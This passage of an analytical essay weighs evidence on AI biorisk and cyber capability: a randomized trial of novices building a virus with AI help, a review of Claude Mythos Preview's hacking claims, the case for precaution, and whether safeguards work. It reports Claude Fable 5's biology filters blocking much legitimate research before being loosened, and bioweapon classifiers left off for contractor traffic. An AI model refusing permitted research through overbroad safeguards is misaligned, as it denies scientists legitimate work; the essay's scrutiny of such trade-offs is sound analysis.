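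The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was success in three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

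No single task showed a significant difference either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success modestly less likely or substantially more likely.

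The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result would occur about 95 per cent of the time if AI had no effect and 64 per cent of the time if it doubled the odds. A reader who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should give the doubling a 40 per cent chance, because 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40. The actual counts were slightly worse with AI, which justifies a somewhat lower estimate.

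The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not quickly turn novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out moderate help or show that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions before anyone had run such a trial.

The trial also cannot show how much newer models would help. The 2025 models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and later tools may make fewer such mistakes. But the trial is also a reason to be wary of test scores. By 2025, models had beaten experts on written biology tests, yet they gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22, but that score alone does not show that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

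Skilled users might benefit more, because they can spot errors and ask better questions. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. This suggests that the concern about skilled users is more than theoretical, but it doesn't show how much the models helped them.

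Users' impressions are weak evidence that a model helped them. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants told Anthropic that they could not have completed the task without Mythos 5.1, but no group tried it without the model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A trial that randomly assigned trained biologists to work with or without a current model would be much more informative than asking them how useful it seemed.

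### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, outsiders have been able to compare a company's warning with public evidence. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

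Dividing "hacking ability" in this way made the claim more useful than a general warning that the system "could be dangerous". The public evidence supported the part about exploiting flaws, which is more worrying if attackers get access. The seven-month figure is also a rough guide to how long a restriction might be worthwhile. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would reach a similar level about seven months later, so defenders had roughly that long to repair their software.

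### The case for acting on "could"

A company can later remove a classifier that proves unnecessary, but it can't undo an epidemic that the classifier might have prevented. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that an unprotected model leads to an attack causing $100 billion of damage, and that safeguards would prevent half of such attacks. The safeguards are then worth up to $50 million (0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion), so they could be a sensible purchase even though the attack will almost certainly not happen.

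Waiting for better evidence also takes too long. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks of one another. A company that insisted on a completed trial would always rely on evidence about an older model. Anthropic adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which is when the decision matters most.

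These are strong reasons for precautions that are easy to adopt and reverse, but weaker reasons for burdensome ones, because a precaution's value depends on how likely the danger is.

### Objections, and safeguards that answer them

Critics can object that this reasoning has no stopping point, since someone can almost always imagine a dangerous use that tests have not ruled out. Anthropic's decision to leave Sonnet 4 out shows that the standard can have a limit. But the company has since added safeguards below its higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes. The proposal would work best if developers wrote down in advance which test results would trigger each measure and which would end it.

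Developers would also have to make it harder to change their safety rules unnoticed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 that by the time it reached safety level ASL-3, it would have defined the next one, but then released Opus 4 without publicly doing so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that system. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists another change, to the threshold for novel weapons. Revisions can be sensible, but a company that revises a rule should report how its current models would fare under both versions.

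Another objection is that precautions against one danger can worsen another. A filter that blocks a would-be poisoner may also block a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology. The size of the cut suggests that the first version had stopped a great deal of legitimate research.

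Letting vetted scientists use Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reduces the amount of harmless work that safeguards block, but a company still needs a likelihood estimate to decide which danger deserves the most attention. US intelligence agencies found that the Rumsfeld Commission's 1998 findings also lacked such an estimate. If a company published even a rough range, along with how much harmless work its safeguards block, outsiders could judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

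A company's warning that its product is dangerously capable can also serve as publicity, because it tells people how powerful the product is. Fortune's (2025) coverage of ChatGPT agent put the danger of bioweapons in the headline and OpenAI's lack of definitive evidence in the body. Caution can also bring praise. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach "industry-leading". None of this shows that the companies were insincere, and restricting a product costs them sales.

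Independent assessors who can see unpublished evidence would be the best protection against both exaggeration and false reassurance. *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed, based on public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. But it also noted that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts and had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

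Assessors should also check whether the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or deliberate safety testing. The company disclosed the gap itself, but an assessor who had asked in 2025 which traffic bypassed the classifiers might have found it months earlier.
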